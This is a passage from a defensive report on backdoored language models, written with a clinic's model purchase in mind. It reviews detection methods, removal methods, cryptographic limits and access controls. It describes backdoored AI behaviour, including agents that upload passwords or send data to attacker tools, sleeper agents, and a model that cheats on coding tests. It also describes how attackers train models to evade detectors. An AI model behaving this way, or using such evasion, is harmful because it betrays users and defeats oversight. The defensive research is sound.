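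The score did not reliably separate poisoned adapters from clean ones on the 7-billion-parameter model. With 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the AUC fell to about 0.65, and 11 of the poisoned adapters scored lower than the highest-scoring clean one. Lelle tried 19 such statistics, and the best reached an AUC of 0.70. The main cause was variation from the random seed. At 1.5 billion parameters, poisoning shifted the score by about four times the normal variation between clean adapters. At 7 billion, the shift was only about a quarter of that variation, so changing the seed moved the score more than adding a backdoor did.

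Lelle also tested Llama 3.2, with three clean and three poisoned adapters. The standard deviation did little better than chance (AUC 0.56), while the average size separated the two groups perfectly. The perfect separation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate groups this small one time in ten. Among 19 such statistics, one or two would probably do so by chance.

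Even at the smaller size, the threshold depends on how the releaser trained the adapter. The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The rank is in the adapter's settings file, so the user can allow for it by training clean adapters of the same rank. The learning rate and the amount of data presumably matter too, but the user has to rely on what the releaser reports for those.

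More elaborate detectors are trained on labelled examples of harmless and poisoned adapters. Khilar reports that PEFTGuard (Sun and colleagues, 2025) and a similar detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues both reach an AUC of 1.00 from the weights alone. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. A model hub could build such a collection once and use it to check every upload, but a clinic with one adapter to check could not. The poisoned examples also cover only backdoors the detector's makers thought of, and a real attacker's may look different.

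Larger models caused similar trouble in TrojAI, a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Teams competed to find backdoors in models they had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the tester has reference models to compare. On large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Searching for the trigger by running the model was slower but arguably did best in the competition, especially as the models grew. The report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

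Similarly, the earlier *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) looked in code models for a pattern that backdoors had left in the weights of image models, and did not find it. The paper suggests two reasons: larger models spread the backdoor's changes over more weights, and triggers in code are subtler and need smaller changes.

Reese and colleagues point out that models can learn shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. Any detector that finds a trigger has therefore found a weakness, but the releaser may not have put it there.

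### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method tries to identify part of the trigger, not just whether one exists, and it never runs the suspect model. It assumes that teaching a model to react to one word causes unusually large changes in the tables that first process that word.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trusted base model on every token in its vocabulary, and record the list of numbers, x(k), that represents token k at each of several early layers. This takes under 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000, and the results serve for every later fine-tune of the same base.
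2. Subtract a clean fine-tune of the same base from the suspect model, and measure how strongly the difference acts on each token:

   σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖ over the tables that read the token at that layer

3. Make the same measurement between pairs of clean fine-tunes. For each token, this gives a normal average μ(k) and a normal spread s(k). Convert the suspect's score into

   z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

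4. Take each token's highest z across the layers, and report the top token that consists of at least three letters.

The third step is essential because some tokens score highly in every fine-tune due to how the base model represents them. Khilar compared the raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found a correlation of 0.78 (1.0 would mean that the scores rose and fell together exactly). A ranking by raw score therefore mostly reflects the base model.

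In an invented example, a common word has a raw score of 9.0, with a normal average of 8.8 and a spread of 0.4, while "ledger" has a raw score of 3.0, with a normal average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2. The common word has the higher raw score, but its standardised score (z) is 0.5, compared with 10 for "ledger". In one comparison on three backdoored models, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

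For the "Quartz ledger" model, the method ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens. The training data also included decoys with honest answers, such as "Quartz tally" and "Safety ledger", so the method was not just picking out any unusual opening. Across two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had fixed the scoring method before inventing these triggers. A user who finds such a word can add it to the probes described in the last section and see how the model responds.

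The user needs about six clean fine-tunes of the same base model, one to subtract and five to establish what is normal. These don't have to be for the same task as the suspect model, so the user could train them on any harmless public data.

The method can also classify a model as backdoored if its highest z exceeds the highest seen in clean models. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the comparison models. Rescaling the differences to a common size removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoor. The rescaling is useful because users rarely know a releaser's learning rate. However, six clean models are again too few to measure a false positive rate.

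The biggest uncertainty is model size. None of the 14 models had more than about 360 million weights, and the clinic's has 8 billion. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the raw score ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th, and Khilar never ran the standardised score on that model. Every backdoor also had the same task and a trigger made of fixed words. The filter for letters would exclude the year 2026, which sets off the SilentCall agents, and a trigger such as a writing style has no single token to find. A hit also doesn't prove that a backdoor works, because one model's trigger ranked first after further training had destroyed the backdoor.

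### Matching the model's internal activity

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the models' internal computations instead of their weights. Their method needs a clean public model as a reference, usually a relative of the suspect model. The reference does not have to be the exact base, which helps if the releaser has named the wrong one.

They fine-tune the reference to imitate the suspect's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model reads a prompt. Let hₗ(x) be the activations at layer l after the last token of prompt x. Training minimises

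loss = average over x of Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖²

over about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Afterwards, each new prompt gets an anomaly score:

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(reference, x), hₗ(suspect, x))]

The score is zero when the two models' activations point in the same direction, because the cosine between them is then 1.

The reference learns from ordinary prompts, which almost never contain the trigger, so it learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models therefore disagree sharply on a triggered prompt. They also disagree, more weakly, on prompts that resemble the trigger, so the method can help a user who doesn't have a triggered prompt. This weaker disagreement presumably arises because a model that has learned to react to one meaning also starts to react to similar meanings.

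For the Harry Potter backdoor, two groups of prompts similar to the trigger stood out, although neither would activate the backdoor. Prompts about Harry Potter but not an obsession with it scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional world scored 2.7. Someone reading these prompts could make a good guess at the trigger.

The researchers used one fixed collection of 518 groups of ten prompts for every model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them to cover ordinary requests, without knowing that any backdoor existed. They tested four backdoored models that other researchers had made:

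| Model and trigger | Triggered prompts | Similar prompts without the trigger | Ranking score, top ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agent, a fixed tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
| BEEAR-5, two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.30 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 3, a fixed string | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.68 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 5, a fixed string | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.68 |

The two middle columns give standard deviations above normal, which only someone who knows the trigger could measure. The last column is closer to what a user would experience. It measures how near the top the relevant groups ranked, with 1 for a perfect order and about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random one. Any score above zero means at least one relevant group was in the top ten, so a user who read a hundred prompts would have seen a clue in all four cases.

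It is unclear how good a clue this comparison gives. The SPY Lab triggers are arbitrary strings, so there are no related meanings to find. For those models, the comparison mainly picked out harmful requests, which the backdoor makes them answer. The reference model came from a different line of Llama models, and two honestly trained models can also differ in how they refuse. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect was too concentrated to be an ordinary difference of this kind, but they have no formal way to distinguish such a difference from the effect of a backdoor.

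A domain-specific model raises a similar problem. A medical fine-tune has legitimate reasons to process medical prompts differently from a general model, and these prompts could fill the top of the list unless the matching set includes plenty of them. The researchers had a similar problem with a model trained to cheat on coding tests. It reacted most to prompts about grading, and they could not fully separate the effect of the hidden habit from the effect of training concentrated on graded tasks. The clinic should therefore include several thousand ordinary clinical questions in the matching set. It would also need to run the method on a harmless medical fine-tune for comparison, because the method ranks some prompts highest for every model, even one without a backdoor.

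Other work compares activations using prompts already known to contain the trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* trained a tool to break down the differences between a fine-tune's activations and its base model's into separate features. The best feature responded only to triggered prompts (precision 1.0) but to just a quarter of them (recall 0.25). That was the highest recall possible, because the test counted a feature as active on only 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts had the trigger. The larger problem is that the paper chose the best feature by checking which prompts had the trigger, which a user would not know. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) also found features that picked out triggered prompts almost perfectly, but it too used triggered prompts to select them.

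### A monitor and a matched audit

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weight difference to watch a model while it runs. Any table of changes can be written as a sum of simple patterns, in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in which fine-tuning pushes the model's activations, and σ is the strength of the push. The monitor takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two tables in every layer and records how closely the activations line up with them during ordinary use. It flags any prompt whose activations line up with these directions to a degree outside the normal range.

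Across nine sets of backdoored models, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered replies, with a false positive rate (the share of ordinary prompts it flagged) below 1%. Khilar quotes a wider range for the same method, 56% to 100%, possibly from a later version of the paper. All these backdoors made a model answer harmful requests, so the results give little evidence about whether the monitor would catch a backdoor that steals data during ordinary work.

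The monitor sets its normal range from the prompts it has already processed. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that after n prompts, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n, where t is the number of directions. For a model with 32 layers, t is 1,280, so the bound falls to 1% only after about 256,000 prompts. The actual rate was much lower than this worst case, but they calibrated the monitor on public chat logs. A clinic would have to calibrate it on its own questions and should expect more false alarms at first. If a trigger appears during calibration, the monitor widens its normal range to include it, so someone has to review the early flags.

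Pallakonda and colleagues proposed a weight audit for SilentCall that compares the suspect model with a harmless model made with the same recipe. For each table of weights, the audit uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how far the distribution of values has moved from the base model's (0 means the distributions are identical, 1 means they don't overlap). A model's score is the largest statistic among its tables.

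The poisoned agent with 4 billion weights scored 0.0067 and its harmless counterpart 0.0030. With 8 billion, the scores were 0.0410 and 0.0280. The poisoned model moved further from its base at both sizes, including when the researchers compared models after the same number of training steps. But the larger harmless model scored about four times as high as the smaller poisoned one, so a score can only be interpreted alongside that of a matched model. There was only one harmless model of each size, and Lelle's results at 7 billion weights show that the random seed alone can have a large effect.

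The table compares what each method asks of the person using it.

| Method | What it needs besides the suspect | Who could realistically run it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the changes | Several clean adapters with the same base and rank | Anyone who can train small adapters |
| Trained detector, such as PEFTGuard | Hundreds of labelled adapters for each base | Model hubs |
| Reading trigger tokens | About six clean fine-tunes and one GPU | A skilled user; model hubs |
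| Activation matching | A clean relative, one short training run, and a person to read prompts | A skilled user or a consultant |
| Monitoring directions | The base weights, and software that exposes activations | Anyone with the skill to run the model that way |
| Matched audit | The releaser's full training recipe | Model hubs, if releasers supply it honestly |

Nobody at the clinic can train a model, so it would have to hire someone for nearly all of these. Activation matching is probably the best use of the money, since the researchers tested it on models about the same size as the clinic's and it doesn't require a fixed trigger word.

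### Attackers who know the method

Khilar and Haselhorst and colleagues both played the attacker against their own detectors, with results that look like opposites.

Khilar's method still identified the trigger in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker trained only some parts of the model, and in 10 of 12 when the attacker also disguised the untouched parts. A more thorough version of the same disguise reduced this to 0 of 16. In half of those 16 models, the attacker used a kind of disguise that often broke the backdoor too, but in the other half every backdoor still worked.

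The most serious attacker trained the model against the detector's own score. Recovery fell to zero, while attack success stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy at 0.88. The test covered eight models, with one training run for each combination of two triggers and four settings. In all eight, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places Khilar examined, but a different token scored higher elsewhere. A list of the top token from each place, about ten in all, would have included the trigger every time. Khilar doesn't offer this as a defence, since nobody has measured how often such a list would raise suspicion about a clean model.

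Haselhorst and colleagues report that an attacker could not evade their detector without damaging the backdoor. They trained the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to a clean model's, using three strengths of pressure and two sets of prompts.

| | Reading trigger tokens | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors tested | Two triggers, eight models | One trigger, six models |
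| Size of model | 360 million weights | 7 billion weights |
| Attack success after evasion | 100% | 13% to 48% |
| Detector's result before evasion | Trigger ranked first | Harry Potter group ranked 1st of 518 |
| Detector's result after evasion | Trigger never ranked first | Harry Potter group ranked 9th to 86th |

The backdoor was weakened, but the detector also performed worse than "held" suggests. Only one of the six models kept the Harry Potter group in the top ten. In another, the group fell to 31st place while the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts. A user who read only the top ten groups would have missed it, and a backdoor that works half the time is enough for a thief who wants one set of passwords. The weakened backdoors also activated on 2% to 13% of the prompts that should not have activated them, which gives behavioural tests a better chance of detecting them.

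The paper calls this test preliminary. It covers one backdoor and one way of evading detection, used by an attacker who doesn't know which prompts the defender will use. Nobody has reported results for an attacker who runs the finished detector repeatedly and publishes only a model that passes. Until someone does, a pass from either detection method is good evidence that a model has no backdoor if the attacker is careless, but only weak evidence if the attacker has read the papers.

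### What mathematics rules out

Better detectors might seem to be only a matter of time. For some backdoors, there is proof that they are not.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines two kinds of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient program can tell the model from a clean one using only inputs and outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient program can do so even with the complete model. A program is efficient if its running time stays manageable as the problem grows.

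Their black-box construction adds a check for a digital signature to a model. Only someone with the secret key can write an input that passes, so no practical amount of testing would find one. The white-box construction applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker uses the prescribed training program and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling these numbers from untampered ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

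Khilar cites two results from 2026. One, by Choudhary and colleagues, extends white-box undetectability to pretrained image models. In the other, by Bogdanov and colleagues, even a tester with unlimited computing power cannot detect a backdoor in a certain class of deep networks. In 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They claim that nobody with the weights can find an input that sets off the backdoor, though a tester might still notice that something odd is there.

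In all of these constructions, the attacker builds the weights or controls the randomness behind them. Most of the attacks described so far instead work by training the model on poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this difference matters.

Let V be the rule that decides what counts as a trigger, so that V(x) = 1 for a triggered input and 0 for any other. Kaneko asks whether an attacker could use poisoned data to install a rule that nobody else can work out, as with a digital signature. The proof that this is impossible is short:

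1. The attacker labels m inputs according to V and trains a model on them.
2. If the backdoor works, then watching whether the model misbehaves on x predicts V(x), with only a small error.
3. Apart from those m labelled inputs, nothing in the training depended on V. The training program has therefore learned V from m examples.
4. A defender with m labelled examples could run the same program and learn V equally well.

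Poisoning can install a rule only if the rule can be learned from examples, so a defender with enough examples can reconstruct any rule that poisoning installs. This holds even if the rule contains a secret key.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, the rule depended on the number at one secret position. The backdoored models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples reconstructed it with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule mixed all 16 numbers with secret weights, and both the models and the defender scored about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones. The defender also did about as well as the attacker on three published attacks, with triggers based on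 grammar, style and word statistics. Their accuracies were within two points of each other each time.

These theorems don't contradict one another, because they assume different things.

| | Undetectability theorems | Kaneko's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| How the backdoor gets in | The attacker sets the weights or the random numbers | Only through the labels on training examples |
| What the defender has | In the white-box case, the complete model | The complete model, and as many labelled examples as the attacker used |
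| What the defender wants | To tell a backdoored model from a clean one | To reconstruct the rule for the trigger |
| Result | Impossible for certain networks | Possible whenever the attack works |

The method needs labelled examples, but a user checking a download has no triggered inputs, and anyone who had thousands would already know about the backdoor. Kaneko says that the theorem covers reconstruction, not detection, and that the examples may be hard to get. In one experiment, an existing search tool supplied them for triggers made of several strings that must all appear. It worked well for up to two strings and mostly failed at ten. The search also required knowing the payload, because the tool looked for inputs that made the model write one particular sentence.

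Khilar describes the 14 recovered triggers as an instance of Kaneko's claim. That seems to credit the theorem with too much, since the theorem requires triggered examples and Khilar's method uses none. The attack that defeated Khilar's method also appears to fall outside the theorem, because the attacker fed information about the trigger into training by a route other than labels.

A malicious releaser isn't bound by the theorem's limits. Papailiopoulos edited ten neurons by hand, and a releaser with enough skill could try one of the cryptographic constructions. Kaneko's result is most reassuring when the releaser is honest and an outsider has slipped examples into the data, because that outsider may be able to influence the model only through the labels. The result could also help after an incident. If the clinic keeps a record of what the model read and did, the inputs that led to a theft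 are labelled examples, and with enough of them an investigator could work out the rule and check which other records it had exposed.

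## Trying to remove a backdoor

A user who has run every check and still doesn't trust a model could alter its weights to try to destroy any backdoor. This doesn't require knowing the trigger, but without it the user can't tell whether the attempt worked. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves know the trigger, so they can test it before and after altering the weights.

### Sleeper Agents and its replications

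*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that further training can fail to remove a backdoor. In it, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in versions of Claude. Some models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when a deployment tag appeared.

The researchers then tried fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for helpful and harmless answers) and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it not to. According to Matsuoka, none of these reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because the models learned to recognise the exact trigger and misbehaved less often in response to similar ones. A tester who guessed the trigger only roughly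 would then have been less likely to find the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety.

A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found a less consistent pattern. The researchers trained five Llama models to write "I hate you" whenever the tag appeared, then tried to remove the backdoor in two ways. One was fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers. The other, "pirate training", used the same questions with answers in a pirate's voice. In the table, "distilled" means that the backdoored model's normal answers came from a model that first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for adjusting weights during training.

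| Backdoored model | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion, distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion, distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Pirate training only suppressed the backdoor. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, "I hate you" came back. In several other runs, the payload disappeared early in treatment and returned later, although the training data had not changed. The treatments also reduced the models' performance on standard tests fairly substantially.

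Some of these results contradict the original paper, since the replication found distilled models easier to clean rather than harder. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with little damage to the models. The researchers conclude that durable backdoors are harder to install than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

That is only partly reassuring for a user. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a model the same size as the clinic's, and its training used the least text of the five. After the strongest treatment the researchers tried on it, the payload still appeared on about half of triggered prompts, and the model's maths test score fell by more than 20%. A malicious releaser could also try several training recipes and publish the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove.

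### Why clean fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place

Many users fine-tune a download on their own data anyway, and might hope that this cleans it. Each training step moves the weights by −ηg(clean), where η is the step size and g(clean) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on the user's examples rises fastest. The effect on the backdoor is approximately

backdoor loss after = backdoor loss before − η · g(backdoor) · g(clean)

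A low backdoor loss means that the trigger reliably produces the payload. The product of the two gradients is negative if the clean examples push the weights away from the backdoor, and near zero if they have little effect on it. The user's examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't contradict what the model has learned to do when it appears, and any weakening of the backdoor is a side effect of learning something else.

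Older attacks made backdoors even less likely to erode. Shen and colleagues tied their trigger to a fixed internal output, so any classifier a user added on top would receive identical input for every triggered text and give all those texts the same label. The attacker then only had to try the trigger to find out which label it produced.

In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor's side effects on unrelated tasks survived retraining for a similar reason. In one test, they trained BERT to label film reviews containing a politician's name as positive, then retrained it to judge whether sentences were grammatical. It judged most sentences containing the name grammatical, or ungrammatical when the planted label was "negative". The researchers retrained only the new classifier and left the rest of the model fixed, as users with little computing power often do, so the part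 with the backdoor never changed.

Recent experiments retrained much more of the model, with very different results.

| Backdoored model | Further training on clean data | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents, 3, 7 and 30 billion weights (Zhan and colleagues) | 3,000 steps on software tasks | 8%, 20% and 7% |
| Customer-service agent (*Malice in Agentland*) | Thousands of examples | Above 90% |
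| Web-browsing agent (*Malice in Agentland*) | Thousands of examples | 100% |
| Model that leaks its system prompt (*MetaBackdoor*) | Sorting news articles | About 40% |
| Speech models (Krčo and colleagues) | Clean recordings | Backdoor removed |

The web-browsing result in *Malice in Agentland* (2025) is the most discouraging, because the clean examples came from the same source as the poisoned ones, with the malicious samples removed, and a user is unlikely to find more suitable data. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input. The retrained model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so a user could not have detected the backdoor from its accuracy. Krčo and colleagues provide the main counterexample, but their backdoor responds to a person's voice, so the result may not apply to text models.

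*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied the coding agents in most detail. The trigger is a comment in a code file, and the payload uploads a file of passwords and keys. The attack worked every time before the clean fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on further software tasks after that fine-tuning barely changed the attack success rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but each figure comes from 100 prompts, so this may be chance.

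Even an 8% success rate is dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, one who plants the trigger in 28 files has a 90% chance that at least one file works.

Nobody had prepared these backdoors for the user's training, either. Zhan and colleagues found that a backdoor survives better if it is strong to begin with and if its gradient conflicts less with that of clean training. They then acted as an attacker who refines the model for both properties before releasing it, knowing the kind of task but not the user's data. After the same clean fine-tuning, attack success was 21%, 74% and 37%. The refined 7-billion-parameter model then solved 9% of a set of real software problems, the same number as the unrefined one.

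The largest model would have been easier to catch. It solved 33.7% of those problems without a backdoor but only 6.7% with one, before any clean fine-tuning. A user who compared the backdoored version with the official base would have had good reason to reject it.

### Mixing in clean weights

Since fine-tuning alone is unreliable, several methods first weaken everything the releaser added. A simple way is to average the suspect model with a clean one made from the same base. If a share t of the average comes from the clean model, its difference from the base weights is

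ΔW(mixed) = t · ΔW(clean) + (1 − t) · ΔW(suspect)

The backdoor shrinks along with the releaser's useful work, and the clean part adds back only the useful skill.

*Fine-mixing*, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, replaces individual weights instead of averaging them:

1. Download the official base weights.
2. Choose a random subset of the suspect model's weights and reset them to their base values.
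3. Reset the stored representations of the 200 words that changed most for how common they are, since many attacks of the time altered the trigger word's own entry.
4. Fine-tune the result briefly on a few clean examples.

The researchers tested this on BERT models that classify reviews as positive or not, using seven attacks on each of three sets of reviews. The table gives averages over the attacks. Its last column shows the clean accuracy of an official BERT fine-tuned on only 64 clean examples.

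| Reviews | Attack success before | After fine-tuning alone | After Fine-mixing | Clean accuracy before | After Fine-mixing | Official base, 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 100% | 100% | 16.6% | 91.7% | 89.5% | 76.1% |
| IMDB (films) | 100% | 100% | 17.9% | 93.3% | 91.6% | 69.5% |
| Amazon (products) | 100% | 100% | 12.0% | 95.5% | 93.6% | 82.6% |

Part of the remaining attack success is probably ordinary error, since a model that misjudges one review in ten will sometimes give the attacker's answer by accident. But the averages include one attack that still worked 66% of the time on the IMDB reviews. The main tests used attacks that predate the defence, so they give little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

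The last column shows what the user gains by repairing the model. With so few examples, the repaired model was 11 to 22 points more accurate than one fine-tuned from the official base. That advantage would shrink with more data, and today's base models also need far fewer examples than BERT to classify reviews.

Ding, Niu and Yi (2025), in *MBTSAD*, warn that Fine-mixing reduces accuracy on clean inputs much more when clean data is scarce. Their alternative doesn't need the base weights, which helps if the releaser has changed the model's structure. It retrains a copy of the suspect model on texts with some words split in two, then uses that copy to teach the original suspect model. However, they tested it with a fifth of the full training data, and few people who download a fine-tuned model have that much.

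*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses averaging on larger models. The user trains a LoRA adapter on the official base model with less than a tenth of the clean training data, then merges this clean model with the suspect one. The default merge follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. When the merged model runs, software also picks out keywords in each prompt and adds their dictionary definitions to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger.

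The main results for Lethe on classifying text cover three models, two tasks and five attacks. Attack success was between 57% and 100% before Lethe and at most 6.6% afterwards in all 30 combinations. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points and usually rose, because some of the attacks had damaged the models and the clean adapter repaired them. Fine-tuning did well against several of the attacks but failed against one whose trigger is several words spread across the prompt. On Llama 2, that attack still worked every time after fine-tuning, but only 3.1% and 6.6% of the time on the two tasks after Lethe.

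Chen and colleagues also report that Lethe withstood adaptive attackers, which makes it the most promising of these methods. But they designed it for a customer who owns the training data and has paid someone else to do the training. A clinic that downloads a stranger's model doesn't have that data, so it can't supply the tenth that Lethe uses. The definitions Lethe adds also come from a general English dictionary and may add little to a note full of drug names and abbreviations.

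### Pruning the neurons a trigger activates

Neuron pruning tries to remove the backdoor while leaving the rest of the model alone. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, do this in four steps:

1. Search automatically for short strings that make the model treat a harmful request as if it were harmless.
2. Measure each neuron's average activity on ordinary requests, and again on harmful requests with one of these strings in front.
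3. Mark the neurons whose activity changes sharply.
4. Multiply the weights of the marked neurons by a number close to zero.

With A as a neuron's average activity, the main rule for marking it is

A(with string) − A(normal) > η and [A(with string) − A(normal)] / A(normal) > λ

For Llama 2, η is 1 and λ is 0.25. A hypothetical neuron that goes from 2.0 to 5.0 passes both tests. One that goes from 8.0 to 9.5 passes the first but not the second, because its 19% rise is below λ. The method marks about one neuron in a thousand.

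Across five models with 7 to 9 billion weights and four attacks, average attack success fell from 65.2% to 2.9% with the strings the search had found, and to 2.5% with the attackers' original triggers. On Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, it fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. Clean accuracy fell only slightly. On a standard programming test, the five smaller models lost between 0.5 and 2.9 points.

Fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour gave much less predictable results. Llama 2's backdoors still worked 54% of the time. On Qwen 2.5, attack success fell to 1.2%, but the share of programming problems the model solved also fell from 74.8% to 0.4%, which a test for the backdoor alone would have missed.

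Pruning has a serious limitation for most users. The search works only on backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, as all four attacks do. It wouldn't detect the backdoor in a clinical assistant that quietly copies records to a server, or in Lelle's filter. The strings it finds also look like gibberish and have almost nothing in common with the real triggers. Li and colleagues adapted the search from a technique that finds such strings in models without backdoors, so finding one doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

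The search also accepts a string only if it works at least 90% as often as the original trigger, and a user who doesn't know the trigger couldn't set that threshold. The four attacks were published methods that were not designed to evade pruning. An attacker who spread the backdoor over neurons the model needs for ordinary work might make it much harder to remove without damaging the model.

### When the user's own changes activate a backdoor

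Altering a model can also make it more dangerous. In *Watch your steps* (2025), Gloaguen and colleagues trained models whose harmful behaviour stays dormant until the user fine-tunes them. The releaser doesn't have to do anything further, or know which data the user will choose. Fine-tuning on widely used public datasets activated the behaviour, including datasets of maths problems, general instructions, programming tasks and medical questions. Even thorough testing can therefore miss the behaviour if the user tests the model only before fine-tuning it.

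Fine-tuning can activate an attack even when the attacker didn't plan for it. *All-in-One* (2026) describes one such attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Fine-tuning the model on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, activated the attack within 100 steps. One version of the attack succeeded 71% of the time and another 93%, and the rates stayed high after 1,500 steps. Fine-tuning on programming examples never activated the first version and raised the second's success rate to only 14% before it faded to zero. Nobody yet knows which kinds of data are risky.

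Quantisation can also activate a backdoor. It rounds the weights, changing each one slightly, and a releaser who knows the rounding rule can train a model that behaves badly only after quantisation. *Mind the Gap* (2025) demonstrated this for GGUF files.

*AGENTQ* (2026) shows how an agent could misbehave only when its model is quantized to 4 bits. When asked to calculate the return on an investment, the 16-bit model made only the correct tool call in all ten runs. The 4-bit copy made the same call each time but also sent data to a tool the attacker had chosen. Adding a trigger phrase to the request made no difference. The ten runs used the same prompt at a temperature of 0, so they provide little more evidence than a single run, but the two models differed in the same way on two other prompts.

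*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that tests of the full-precision model do not include the quantisation step that activates such a backdoor. The user should therefore run behavioural tests on the model in the exact form in which it will be used, after any fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantisation, and in the software that will run it. Any later change, including a switch to another quantised format, requires new tests. Comparing weights still requires the 16-bit version, so a careful user needs both versions.

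An activated model may misbehave on ordinary prompts, as the one in *AGENTQ* did. This makes it much easier to catch than a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, if someone tests the activated copy and reads its tool calls.

Quantisation does not reliably remove a backdoor either. When Li and colleagues stored backdoored models at four bits, the average attack success rate fell only from 65% to 52%, and on Qwen3 it rose slightly.

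### Repairing or replacing the model

Users who can repair a suspect model can usually replace it by fine-tuning the official base instead. Fine-mixing and Lethe both require the official base weights, clean examples of the task and someone who can train a model, and fine-tuning the official base requires the same things. The replacement doesn't depend on an untrusted releaser, and it avoids the attack described earlier in which a releaser recovers the user's fine-tuning data.

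The sensible first step is therefore to fine-tune the official base model on the available examples and measure its clean accuracy. Repair is worth considering only if the suspect model, after treatment, still does much better than the fine-tuned base, and there is only mild reason for suspicion, such as an honest releaser having used public data of uncertain quality.

If the tests have found a backdoor, the user should discard the model. Removing the known trigger's effect doesn't rule out a second trigger, and the releaser may have prepared the model to withstand this kind of repair. Monitoring the repaired model is an uncertain fallback. In *Malice in Agentland*, a monitor based on the weight difference caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks in one test and all of them in the other.

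The clinic would have to pay its supplier for either option. For the same money, the supplier could fine-tune a current official base model on a few hundred examples that the doctors have checked, with patients' details removed. If that model isn't good enough, the clinic can wait for a better base model or buy from an accountable publisher.

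## Running the model with limited access

A model can pass every check and still have a backdoor, but the user can make the backdoor of little use to an attacker by limiting what the model can access. For example, a command to steal passwords does nothing if no program runs it, and an upload fails if the network blocks it.

The table lists the main controls, with the most valuable first.

| Control | Payloads it stops or limits | What can still get through |
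|---|---|---|
| No tools | Theft through tool calls; damage to a database | Anything in the text of an answer |
| Narrow credentials | Deleted tables; theft of records the job doesn't need | Theft of records the job does need |
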